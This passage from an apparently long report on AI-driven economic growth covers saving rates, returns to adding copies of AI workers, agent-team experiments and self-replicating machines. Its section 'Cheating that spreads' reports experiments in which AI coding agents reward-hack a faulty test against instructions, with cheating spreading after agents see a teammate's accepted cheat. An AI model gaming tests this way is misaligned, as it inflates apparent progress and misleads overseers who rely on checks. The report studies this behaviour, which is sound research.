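| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.5 years | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% | 3.8 years | 6.6 years | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |

Even at a savings rate of 20%, energy production doubles in less than six years if there are no construction delays. That is faster than the AK formula implies, partly because running existing plants for more hours raises output immediately.

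Saving more than about 70% does not speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make capital goods are already working at full capacity and need time to expand.

The simulation also keeps consumption at or above its present level. Each savings rate is therefore an upper limit, and the share of output actually invested is lower at first. Even if consumption never grows, that share passes 60% only after about two years and approaches 90% after four, so a limit of 70% has no effect in the early years.

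Low saving slows growth more later on than at first. Without construction delays, the second doubling takes about 1.4 years at the highest savings rates and 2.8 years at a rate of 30%. Within a few years, economies in the simulation that save 60–80% also consume more than those that save less, because they have become so much larger.

In another version, consumption starts growing quickly after one year, and the first doubling takes about 3.2 years instead of 2.4. So the first doubling does not require extreme thrift, but later growth depends on how much people keep saving as they get richer.

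### Competition between countries and firms

The saving rule describes owners who care only about their own consumption. Binder argues that rivalry would make countries and companies reinvest more than the rule implies. In his example, two countries start at the same size. One reinvests everything and grows at 0.80 a year, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.40. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second, and after five years more than seven times as much.

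This is a good reason to expect high investment in countries that fear each other, since an economy that size could also build far more weapons. But a government that expected war soon might put its output into weapons right away, as the United States did in the 1940s, even though weapons do not produce more capital. The example also leaves out foreign investment. The thrifty country could build factories in the other one, which would narrow the gap in production but not in ownership.

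The argument is weaker for companies. A company that pays out its profits to shareholders may lose market share to faster-growing rivals, but the shareholders can still spend the money. Competition affects which companies grow, but not how much the whole economy saves. Total saving would rise only if shareholders left more of their income invested, or if the shareholders who reinvest more came to own most of the capital.

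### When the most patient owners hold most of the capital

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the second of these outcomes. Today, as savers add capital, returns fall and wages rise, which limits how far the largest savers can pull ahead. If machines can do all the work, this limit disappears, and an owner who saves a larger share of the same return keeps pulling further ahead of the others indefinitely.

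They conclude that most capital would eventually belong to people who started out rich, saved the most, took the amount of risk that maximizes long-run growth, and committed themselves or their heirs to keep doing so. Family trusts can already prevent heirs from spending an inheritance quickly. American foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if returns were ten times today's.

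An example shows how quickly this could raise average saving. Suppose every owner earns 59% a year on their capital, and thrifty owners reinvest 80% of those earnings while the others reinvest 40%. If each group starts with half the capital, the average share reinvested rises from 60% to about 71% after five years and 77% after ten. If the thrifty owners start with only a tenth of the capital, the average starts at 44%, and they need about nine years to own half, by which time the economy has doubled four times. So this effect might come too late to matter much for the first few doublings, unless thrifty owners already hold most of the capital.

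Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (2022) describes research by Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi, who found that the top tenth of American earners save a far larger share of their income than everyone else. Trammell and Patel add that company shares are even more concentrated than wealth overall, and that 42% of Americans own none. Automation would shift income from wages to shareholders, so the average saving rate could rise even if nobody changed their habits.

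The same mechanism appears in research on how to weigh future costs. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) explains that when people with different discount rates count equally at first, the most patient people's views dominate in the very long run.

### Saving before automation arrives

People may change how much they save as soon as they expect automation, which would affect how much capital the economy has when automation begins. Saving could fall because people expect to become rich, or rise because they fear missing out.

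In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) work out how the first of these motives would affect interest rates. If people expect to be much richer, they want to borrow against that future wealth and consume some of it now. Interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Replacing g* with the interest rate in the saving rule gives the size of the effect. With ρ = 0.01 and θ = 1.5, the interest rate is 4% when people expect growth of 2%, and 46% when they expect growth of 30%.

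The prospect of a catastrophe works in the same direction, because people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) argues that such beliefs should affect the prices even of assets with no direct connection to AI, such as American government bonds. In their original post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low long-term interest rates that investors either do not expect transformative AI for decades or are badly wrong.

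In a fully automated AK economy, the productivity of machines fixes the return on capital, so if people want to consume more, they save less and growth slows. Before automation, the same desire to consume raises interest rates, which makes ordinary factories more expensive to build. Expecting explosive growth could make people want to consume more beforehand, and so reduce some of the investment that would prepare for it.

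Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, adds a reason to save more. In his model, AI takes over all work at an unknown date, and households then divide a fixed amount of AI labor in proportion to their wealth at that moment. Each household therefore saves more to get a larger share. Since they all do this, nobody's share rises, and everyone has consumed less than they wanted to.

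Using two sets of forecasts for when AI will arrive, Maresca finds that households at first save around 80% of output and that one-year interest rates are 10–16%. Without the race for AI labor, interest rates start at about 3%, and for the first 5 to 12 years people run down capital to consume more than the economy produces.

Maresca himself calls the savings rates extreme. The result also depends on a fixed supply of AI labor. If firms could build more AI workers, as they can in an AK economy, people who were poor when AI arrived could still buy some later, so being rich at the start would matter less. The model is more useful for showing that expecting AI could raise both saving and interest rates than for predicting the level of either.

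Uncertainty can also make people save more as a precaution. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarizes a model by Jessica and Jonathan Wachter in which this motive is strong, and an AI boom raises the interest rate on safe assets by only half a percentage point. Workers have shown little sign of doing this so far. In surveys for the Boston Fed's *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, American workers who feared losing their jobs to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save less over the next year. Some of them may already have been short of money. Their saving plans would have little effect on total investment anyway, because most capital belongs to other people.

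### New goods, taxes and danger

The saving rule already includes one reason for people to save less as they get richer, because θ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. The rule holds θ constant however rich they become, although nobody has observed a country whose consumption doubles every two years.

If AI quickly produced better medicine or entertainment, people would have more reason to spend now, but if they expected the best products to come later, they would have more reason to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the interest-rate argument because economic growth can take different forms. An extra dollar quickly becomes less useful to people if growth only brings more of the same goods, but it could stay useful if there are new things to buy.

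Taxes could reduce saving more predictably. If a government taxed the return on capital at 30% and paid the money out equally to everyone, savers would keep a return of 41% a year instead of 59%. With ρ = 0.1 and θ = 1.5, growth would fall from 33% to 21% a year. Trammell and Patel favor heavy taxes on capital to limit inequality, but they acknowledge that such taxes would reduce growth more than they do today, because growth would depend on saving. A flat tax on consumption would avoid this problem, since it takes the same share whether people spend now or later.

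Competition between countries would make high taxes on capital hard to maintain. An investor with equal amounts in two countries could put all new investment into the one with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel note that at a 5% return, the investor would take around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the other country. At a 59% return, it would take about eight months.

A yearly risk of losing everything to war, confiscation or human extinction has much the same effect as impatience, because it adds directly to ρ. At θ = 1.5, a risk of 10% a year lowers growth by about 7 percentage points. The worked example already allows for a risk of that size, because its ρ of 0.1 is far above what the surveyed economists recommend. If the risk were 30% a year and people were otherwise patient, growth would still be about 19% a year, and output would double in less than four years.

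## Experiments and estimates on adding more copies of AI workers

How much an economy reinvests determines how many AI workers it can afford, but not how much each additional one contributes. A second million copies might add as much as the first million or almost nothing, depending on their equipment and the kind of work they do. For research, the duplication exponent λ summarizes how much extra copies add. Economists have mostly assumed a value for λ, but experiments with teams of AI agents (AI systems that use tools to work through a task in many steps) now provide some evidence.

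### Why a second million may add less

The simplest reason is a shortage of machines or chips. This is the reverse of the factory owner's problem, with a second crew but no second set of machines. The shortage disappears if the economy adds equipment as fast as it adds copies, but three other problems remain.

Some steps in a job must be done one after another, so adding copies doesn't speed them up. If 5% of a job is strictly sequential and any number of copies can share the rest, N copies finish it 1/(0.05 + 0.95/N) times as fast as one copy. Twenty copies are about 10 times as fast, 100 are about 17 times as fast, and no number can be more than 20 times as fast. More chips let more copies run, but only faster chips or better methods shorten the sequential part.

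Copies also duplicate each other's effort, and two researchers who run the same experiment learn little more than one would. Copies of the same model share its blind spots too, so adding more of them doesn't help find ideas the model would never think of. Buying more equipment doesn't reduce either problem, but better organization can reduce duplication, and training the copies differently can reduce shared blind spots.

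With λ = 0.5, as in the earlier example, the second million copies add 41% as much output as the first million. With λ = 0.75, they add 68% as much, and 100 times as many researchers produce about 32 times the output instead of 10 times.

A constant λ can't describe a strictly sequential step, though. In the 5% example, going from one copy to two is equivalent to a λ of 0.93, but going from 100 to 200 is equivalent to a λ of only 0.12. Trammell (2026) objects to standard growth models for this reason in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

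In Trammell's model, the tools for dividing up research and recombining the results limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. The limit rises as these tools improve. If it rises as fast as the number of researchers, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly, growth may still explode, but later, or it may settle at a higher steady rate.

### Faster and abler copies

Faster copies also get through the sequential steps faster. In the same example, 100 copies that each run ten times as fast would finish the job 168 times as fast as one ordinary copy, while the limit for ordinary copies is 20 times. At λ = 0.5, it takes 100 ordinary researchers to match one who does everything ten times as fast, including experiments. A researcher who only thinks faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

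*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that let the same chips do more AI research from improvements that reduce the share of research tasks only people can do. It treats tasks as hard to substitute for one another, so adding more copies of an AI that can't do every task would soon be held up by the tasks only people can do. A more capable AI could take over some of those tasks.

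Variety among workers also matters. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human teams, but says that today's AI teams are much less varied.

### Teams compared with single agents

Whether a team does better than one agent depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of teams on six sets of tasks, testing 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. Each team had the same tools and total reasoning budget as a single agent.

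On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for single agents. One member could read company filings while another followed the news. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent made a wall in three steps, while a team split the job among members who looked up a recipe and checked an inventory that everyone could already see. Averaged across all the tasks, teams did about as well as single agents.

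This experiment measures how well work can be divided among agents, not how much extra copies add, because each team had to share one agent's budget. Its main comparisons also used at most four agents.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organization in which a chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialist agents. Lines of code grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification or a single answer.

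These exponents are probably too low, because N leaves out the chief executive, who also works. If the chief executive writes as much code as a specialist, the exponents rise to roughly 0.57 overall, 0.91 for open-ended tasks and 0.43 for other tasks. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. That increase would reduce each agent's output by about a fifth, too little to explain most of the shortfall. Coordination may slow larger teams more. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent has the least text to process when there are about eight agents, and the amount rises as more are added.

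The largest controlled test, reported in *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), used up to 1,024 agents. Teams of agents had six hours to rebuild large existing programs from scratch without internet access, and their score was the number of tests the new versions passed.

| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc (a document converter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
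| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

We can't read λ directly from these scores, because they can't exceed 100% and the last tests may be much harder than the first. The time a team needs to reach a given score is closer to what λ measures. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests when Zhan and colleagues checked after 30 minutes, while 8 agents had done so by the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4. This estimate is imprecise because the checks were far apart, and it comes from agents reproducing a known program rather than discovering anything.

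Much larger groups can do real research. Zarov and colleagues note that in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, the group that made the final proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. Without a smaller group working on the same problem for comparison, we can't tell what the last 9,000 agents added.

### Duplicated research

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed time. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Four agents working in parallel did no better than one at improving nanochat, a small language model. On an optimization problem from a programming contest, their average best score was 21% higher than a single agent's, but it rose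 by only 1.2% in the second half of the experiment. Letting agents communicate did not prevent such plateaus.

One reason is that agents with the same information often choose the same next step. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes while rewriting a software library. One improved the program, and another then started from that version. Both next added the same check and submitted nearly identical code two minutes apart, for the same score. They noticed and recorded the overlap but soon duplicated each other's work again.

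Giving agents specialized roles can improve their results. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to write faster programs for AI chips. Teams that shared results and had specialized roles wrote programs that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those written by agents working independently. Teams that shared results but had no roles did worse than teams with both in all seven comparisons. So λ depends partly on how people organize the agents, and it could rise as people get better at organizing them.

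Duplicated work can be worth paying for if speed matters more than cost. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three AI laboratories working in parallel reached higher accuracy sooner than one did, but they cost $280 instead of $92 and sometimes repeated each other's experiments.

### Repeated attempts and shared errors

Copies of an AI worker can attempt the same problem separately, and someone can keep the best answer. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with ten attempts and 99.5% with fifty. But a 10% success rate could also mean that the model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the others, in which case more attempts add nothing.

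Zarov and colleagues found that eight independent attempts followed by a selection step scored about as well as an organization with eight specialists. A single agent that thought for longer, with the same total output, achieved about four fifths of the organization's gain. The organization's main advantage was speed. They estimate that it took about a third as long as the single agent and slightly more than half as long as the separate attempts.

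Repeated attempts are most useful when correct answers can be recognized reliably, as with a computer-checked proof. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. Without a reliable way to pick out the correct answers, a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

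Averaging forecasts from more AI models also adds little accuracy, because the models tend to make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging any number of them is at best as accurate as averaging 1/r independent forecasters. That limit is about 1.3 independent forecasters for the models and about 3 to 10 for people.

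Copies of one model might be even more alike than models from different companies. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. But researchers can often test an idea instead of voting on it, so shared errors probably reduce λ less than these figures suggest. Shared errors do the most damage when every copy overlooks the same promising idea, because then none of them tests it.

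### Cheating that spreads

Agents that learn from each other's work can also copy bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents could report the fault, submit correct code that failed the test, or cheat, against instructions, by writing code just to pass it.

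Among agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen the system accept a teammate's cheat. Catching cheats reduced their spread but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the team's record also cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%.

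Larger teams are more exposed to cheating because one agent is enough to start it. In teams of 256 without a planted cheater, 2 of 159 agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. At that rate, a team of 256 would have about three such cheaters and a 96% chance of at least one. If a check accepts their work, others may copy it, and apparent progress will exceed real progress.

Adding more agents does not always lead to cheating, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, no agents cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would begin in practice.

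### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If developers add copies much faster than chips, the effect on research progress depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between thought and experiments using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

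As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies used far more of it per researcher. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity at 2.58, which means that researchers can replace computing fairly easily.

But researchers may need experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models kept growing. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that counts how many experiments of that size a company could run, instead of how much computing it used. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the company also runs more experiments.

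The two versions give opposite answers because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, that growing share suggests that it is a good substitute for researchers, but if the relevant price was rising faster than wages, it suggests that researchers cannot easily replace large experiments.

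The difference is large. Suppose a laboratory initially spends equal amounts on researchers and computing, then gets a hundred times as many researchers and no more computing. Before any loss from duplication, its effective research input would rise as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research input |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | none |

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations of companies, and they did not know how much computing went into experiments. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments, so the data can hardly show what happens when that number changes. If the first version were correct, accounting for the size of the models should not have changed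 the answer, but it did.

If chips for experiments grow a hundredfold along with the researchers, research input grows a hundredfold whatever the elasticity. In the second version, this holds only if the models also stay the same size, because larger ones would use up the extra chips. The elasticity therefore matters most when software improves suddenly while the stock of chips stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that training data or the computing power needed to train new models could also run short.

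### What values of λ fit the evidence

Data on human research can be used to estimate λ/(1−φ) but not λ itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, an assumption taken from Bloom and colleagues. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 reduces its estimate of 1−φ from 3.1 to 2.4, so λ/(1−φ) stays slightly below one third. Forecasts of AI progress use values of λ from about 0.4 to 0.75, chosen largely by judgment. Estimates for AI software alone are no more certain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says that the returns to software research could be above or below the level at which progress would accelerate, and that the data are very imperfect.

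The choice matters a lot at first. The table assumes that technology grows by 1% a year until the number of researchers suddenly rises a hundredfold and stays there. Each row uses the value of φ that makes λ/(1−φ) equal to one third.

| λ | Technology growth just after the jump | Growth once technology has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 7% |
| 1 | 100% | 13% |

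The experiments with AI teams fit a wide range of values for λ. The comparison of teams rebuilding pandoc implies about 0.4, and the code-writing organizations imply between 0.3 and 0.9, depending on the task and on how one counts the chief executive. The nanochat result is consistent with zero, but that experiment involved only four agents and one problem. An economy can spread researchers over thousands of problems, which should raise λ above its value for any one of them.

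A λ of 0.3 to 0.8 is therefore reasonable if equipment grows along with the copies, and 0.5 is a sensible middle value. Even 0.3 is above the 0.15 needed for growth to accelerate in the earlier example with φ = −2. But this range comes mostly from tests of up to about a hundred agents on software tasks, and λ could be much lower for a jump from a million copies to a hundred million. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits the performance of AI research agents with a formula in which the benefit of more agents grows only with the logarithm of their number. If that held at large scale, λ would keep falling towards zero. However, the formula already assumes diminishing returns, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

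### Why production is different

These limits apply much less to production, because a second factory with its own crew adds as much as the first. Trammell contrasts this with research, where a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing.

Sequential steps don't limit total output either. A house may take months to build no matter how many workers are on the site, but a hundred crews can build a hundred houses in the same time. Construction delays still slow growth, as they do in Binder's model, but they don't cause diminishing returns to adding crews.

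Shared blind spots also do less damage on average. If a flaw in the AI ruins 2% of the output in one factory, it ruins 2% in a hundred identical factories, which still produce a hundred times as much. But a more serious flaw could stop all of them at once, whereas factories with different managers would rarely all fail together.

The production-only version of the growth argument therefore doesn't depend on λ, but it does assume that each new copy has enough machines, materials and energy. Weak results from adding agents to a single software project are poor evidence against it, because that project needs only one finished program, while an economy can use many more houses, machines and power plants.

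## Self-replicating machine designs and living organisms compared

A factory that can copy itself, including its workforce, is the smallest-scale version of the argument for growth from production alone. Engineers have sketched such factories for decades, and living organisms already copy themselves. Some researchers use both as evidence that an automated economy could eventually double in weeks or even days.

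### A constructor, a copier and instructions

An old objection holds that no machine can copy itself, because it would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann found a way around this. His design has a tape of instructions, a constructor that builds whatever the tape specifies, and a copier. The constructor follows the tape to build a new constructor and a new copier. The copier then duplicates the tape without interpreting it and puts the duplicate in the new machine, so the tape never has to describe itself. Living cells also use DNA both as instructions to follow and as information to copy. According to Scientific American, von Neumann distinguished these two uses several years before molecular biologists did.

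How impressive a self-copying machine is depends on what it starts from. Von Neumann imagined his machine in a sea of spare parts, picking them up until it found the one it needed, which leaves out most of the work, that of making the parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), gives the extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into a finished robot.

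### Closure and imported parts

A system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. Suppose a 100-ton factory can copy itself in a year but must import 5 tons of chips and bearings for each copy, and suppliers can deliver only 50 tons a year. The number of factories doubles every year until there are 16. After that, imports allow only ten new ones a year, so after ten years there are 76 factories instead of 1,024. Reducing the imported share from 5% to 1% raises the total to 264, but growth still becomes linear.

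If the suppliers expand by 5% a year, the number of factories eventually grows by 5% a year too, however quickly each one could copy itself. In the long run, a system that is 95% self-sufficient can therefore grow only as fast as its imports.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) add that the system must make enough of every kind of part, and make it fast enough. Engineers can fill a gap by adding a machine, but that machine may contain parts that the system can't yet make. If each kind of part requires an average of 0.8 further kinds, a list of 1,000 grows to 5,000 and stops, but if the average is one or more, the list never stops growing. Today's industrial economy shows that the list does end, but Freitas and Zachary say that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

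### NASA's lunar factory

The NASA team designed a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and build more of itself from lunar soil, using about 1.7 megawatts of solar power. Robots would dig up the soil, chemical plants would separate it into elements, and other machines would make and assemble the parts.

The team assumed that the 100-ton seed would copy itself in one year. It chose that mass partly because four Apollo missions could have carried about that much. It then estimated that producing 100 tons of parts a year would require 63 to 146 tons of equipment. At that rate, the factory would take about 8 to 17 months to produce its own weight. The one-year assumption falls within this range, but the team called its figures crude estimates.

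These are months of operation. In the team's growth table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because solar panels on the Moon are in darkness half the time. According to the text, output could reach about a million tons a year in ten years, but in the table this takes ten working years, or twenty calendar years.

Reaching the million tons also requires all existing factories to work together on each new one. If each factory builds its own copy, output after the same period is only 51,200 tons a year. Most of the difference comes from how long new equipment stands idle before its factory is complete. The growth rate is about 1 per working year when the factories work together and 0.69 when they work separately. A half-year construction delay made nearly the same difference in the earlier example with Binder's model.

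Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that a system could make 90–96% of its own material. Engineers call the rest "vitamin parts", typically light items that are hard to make, such as chips and precision instruments. The NASA team aimed for 100%, and its design included a chip plant weighing about 7 tons (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*).

The last few percent are expensive because some elements are rare in lunar soil. The team compared three mixes of materials:

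| Mix of materials | Number of elements | Soil processed per kg of product, full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average American use of materials other than fuel, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| American industry, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

For all three, 2 to 14 kg of soil per kg of product is enough for 90% closure. A self-copying factory therefore benefits greatly from using few elements, even if that makes its machines perform worse.

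The factory's computing looks much easier now than it did in 1980. The team estimated that the computer would need 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a phone. The software to run the factory did not exist, but AI might now supply it. The chip plant is less convincing because it would have made 1980s electronics, not the processors that AI runs on.

### Robots that build themselves from desert soil

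In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a similar system for deserts on Earth. Robots 10 to 30 cm long would scrape up soil and carry it to electric ovens as hot as 2,300 °C, which would extract the ten most common elements. Other robots would turn these into solar panels and more robots. Freitas and Merkle report that the population would double every three to six months.

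Lackner and Wendt avoided rare materials because their robots would have had to dig up much more soil to get them. But they did not specify what the robots, the ovens' sensors or the chip plant would be made from, so they did not demonstrate closure. They told a journalist that developing the idea might cost between $1 billion and $100 billion, and that they were only trying to show it was not impossible (Bass, in *Robot, Build Thyself*).

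Bass writes that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover the continent in ten years. The twenty doublings in that time would take it to only about 5,600 square kilometers, slightly less than the area of Delaware. Covering North America would take 32 doublings, or 16 years.

### A machine shop in a one-meter box

The engineer Carl Feynman proposed a smaller system in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024). His "Autofac" is a metal box one meter across that weighs 50 kg and contains robot arms and machine tools about a fifth of normal size. An AI system in a distant data center would control it.

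From the weight and price of the tools in an ordinary machine shop, Feynman estimates that one machinist would take about a year to make them all, and a professional machinist gave him a similar figure. Building everything five times smaller cuts the year to about ten weeks. Working without rest makes the box four times as fast, but he expects its robot arms to be half as fast as a person, so the time halves to five weeks.

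The box builds each copy from a 60-kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, not from raw materials. By weight, the inputs are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else. That 2% includes the chips, cameras and motor controllers, which Feynman acknowledges are far more valuable per kilogram than steel.

Feynman imagines a thousand boxes after one year and a billion after three, by which time the boxes would have built their own windmills and steel mills. Each box would still need about a kilogram of imported parts. For the number of boxes to rise from half a billion to a billion in the last five weeks, suppliers would have to deliver parts for 100 million boxes a week. Unless the electronics industry could grow just as quickly, the number of boxes would soon grow only as fast as the industry did.

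One commenter objected that engineers use plastics and carbide cutting tools for good reasons, so replacing them with steel would make the system less efficient than the existing economy. Feynman replied that he wanted the shortest copying time, as long as the products were worth more than the inputs. Many of his designs would resemble those of a century ago. Binder's calculations support this reasoning, since older production methods that use less machinery raise g*. The calculations do not show that such a small box could copy itself.

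### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

A lathe shrunk to a fifth of its size in every dimension weighs 1/125 as much. If its cutting tool moves at the same speed but makes a cut a fifth as wide and a fifth as deep, it removes 1/25 as much metal per minute. The small lathe can therefore cut the parts for a copy of itself in a fifth of the time the large lathe takes to cut the parts for its own copy.

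Some equipment works less well when it is made smaller. A small furnace has more surface for its volume, so it loses heat faster. Feynman guesses that a steel mill should melt at least a cubic meter at a time, and that one mill could supply 15,000 of his boxes. Those boxes would together weigh 750 tons, so a self-sufficient colony that used its mill's full output would be much heavier than NASA's seed. At small scales, electric motors have to be larger relative to the machines they drive. The NASA team found that its acid-based process for extracting elements would not scale down well below about one ton of equipment.

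An economy of small machines also makes small goods. Feynman's solution is to let the small machines multiply first and build larger ones only at the end. This works for final products such as cars, but less well for steel mills and power lines, which the small machines need while they are multiplying.

Freitas and Merkle compared the replication times and masses of 126 species and 9 machine designs, some of which were only proposals. Among organisms, replication time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass, so an organism 10,000 times heavier takes about ten times as long to replicate. The table compares four machine designs, including Feynman's later one, with this trend.

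| Design | Mass | Replication time in the design | Trend for an organism of that mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-meter machine shop | 50 kg | 5 weeks | 18 months |
| Desert robots | 20 kg | 4.6 months | 14 months |
| Lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 year | 10 years |
| Freitas's self-copying space probe | 443 tons | 54 years | 15 years |

Freitas and Merkle describe the lunar factory, desert robots and space probe as close to the trend, but the lunar factory would replicate ten times faster than the trend predicts. Any agreement with the trend is weak evidence, because all four replication times are assumptions or estimates and nobody has built any of these machines.

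### What engineers have built

Working self-copying machines rely heavily on ready-made parts. The RepRap, a 3D printer, can print its own plastic components but not its motors or control electronics, according to *Are self replicating machines feasible*. It also needs a person to assemble the parts. RepRap's *Doubling time* page describes a scheme, which some people prefer to call "exponential assembly", in which each owner spends a week assembling a printer, prints two more sets of parts and sends them to two other people.

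Freitas and Merkle's comparison also includes a LEGO robot that copied itself in an experiment. It did so much faster than the trend would predict, which they attribute partly to its simplicity. The experiment shows that a machine can assemble a copy of itself, but not how long it would take to make the bricks and motors.

Factories are more relevant to economic growth. In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would make other robots, with only 100 people supervising. Freitas and Zachary saw this as the start of a loop in which cheaper robots make still cheaper robots. But the plant would make only some of the equipment it used, and other companies would supply the steel, chips and electricity.

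### How fast living things multiply

Organisms can multiply much faster than any of these designs:

| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Some bacteria | 20 minutes | Plenty of nutrients |
| Fastest microalgae | about 2 hours | Light and nutrient-rich water |
| Duckweed, a floating plant | 1–2 days | Light and nutrient-rich water |
| Fruit flies | just over 1 day | 29 °C, unlimited food, every egg survives |
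| Rats | about 6 weeks | Plenty of food and space |

In a research note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar use such figures to estimate how fast machines could eventually multiply. They set bacteria aside because organisms this simple may be unable to build up to complex machines. Fruit flies have brains and respond to their surroundings in complicated ways, but they are weak and can't follow arbitrary instructions. Rats are a more cautious comparison. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, probably with the help of nanotechnology, meaning machines that build at a very small scale.

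The fruit-fly figure is a best case. Flies take seven days to become adults, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day, so two flies could become 202 in eight days if every egg survived. The rat figure comes from a school biology textbook. More careful figures are unlikely to change the conclusion, because duckweed and algae also double within days.

Davidson and Hadshar also ask whether robots could get that fast before the Earth ran out of energy for them. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet powered robots that used 100 watts each, there could be 10^14 robots. That is a billion times the 100,000 or so that the industry had built, or 30 doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, it falls to about nine hours by the end, and all 30 take about six years. If the doubling time halves only after every five doublings, it falls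 to about six days.

This calculation is much weaker evidence than the organisms. It extends learning curves from existing industries across a billionfold increase in production. At the fastest rate Davidson and Hadshar consider, robots would end up doubling in less than a second, which suggests that the curves would stop holding long before then. They acknowledge that the calculation leaves out factories and infrastructure, which might improve more slowly than robots.

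### The right comparison for an economy

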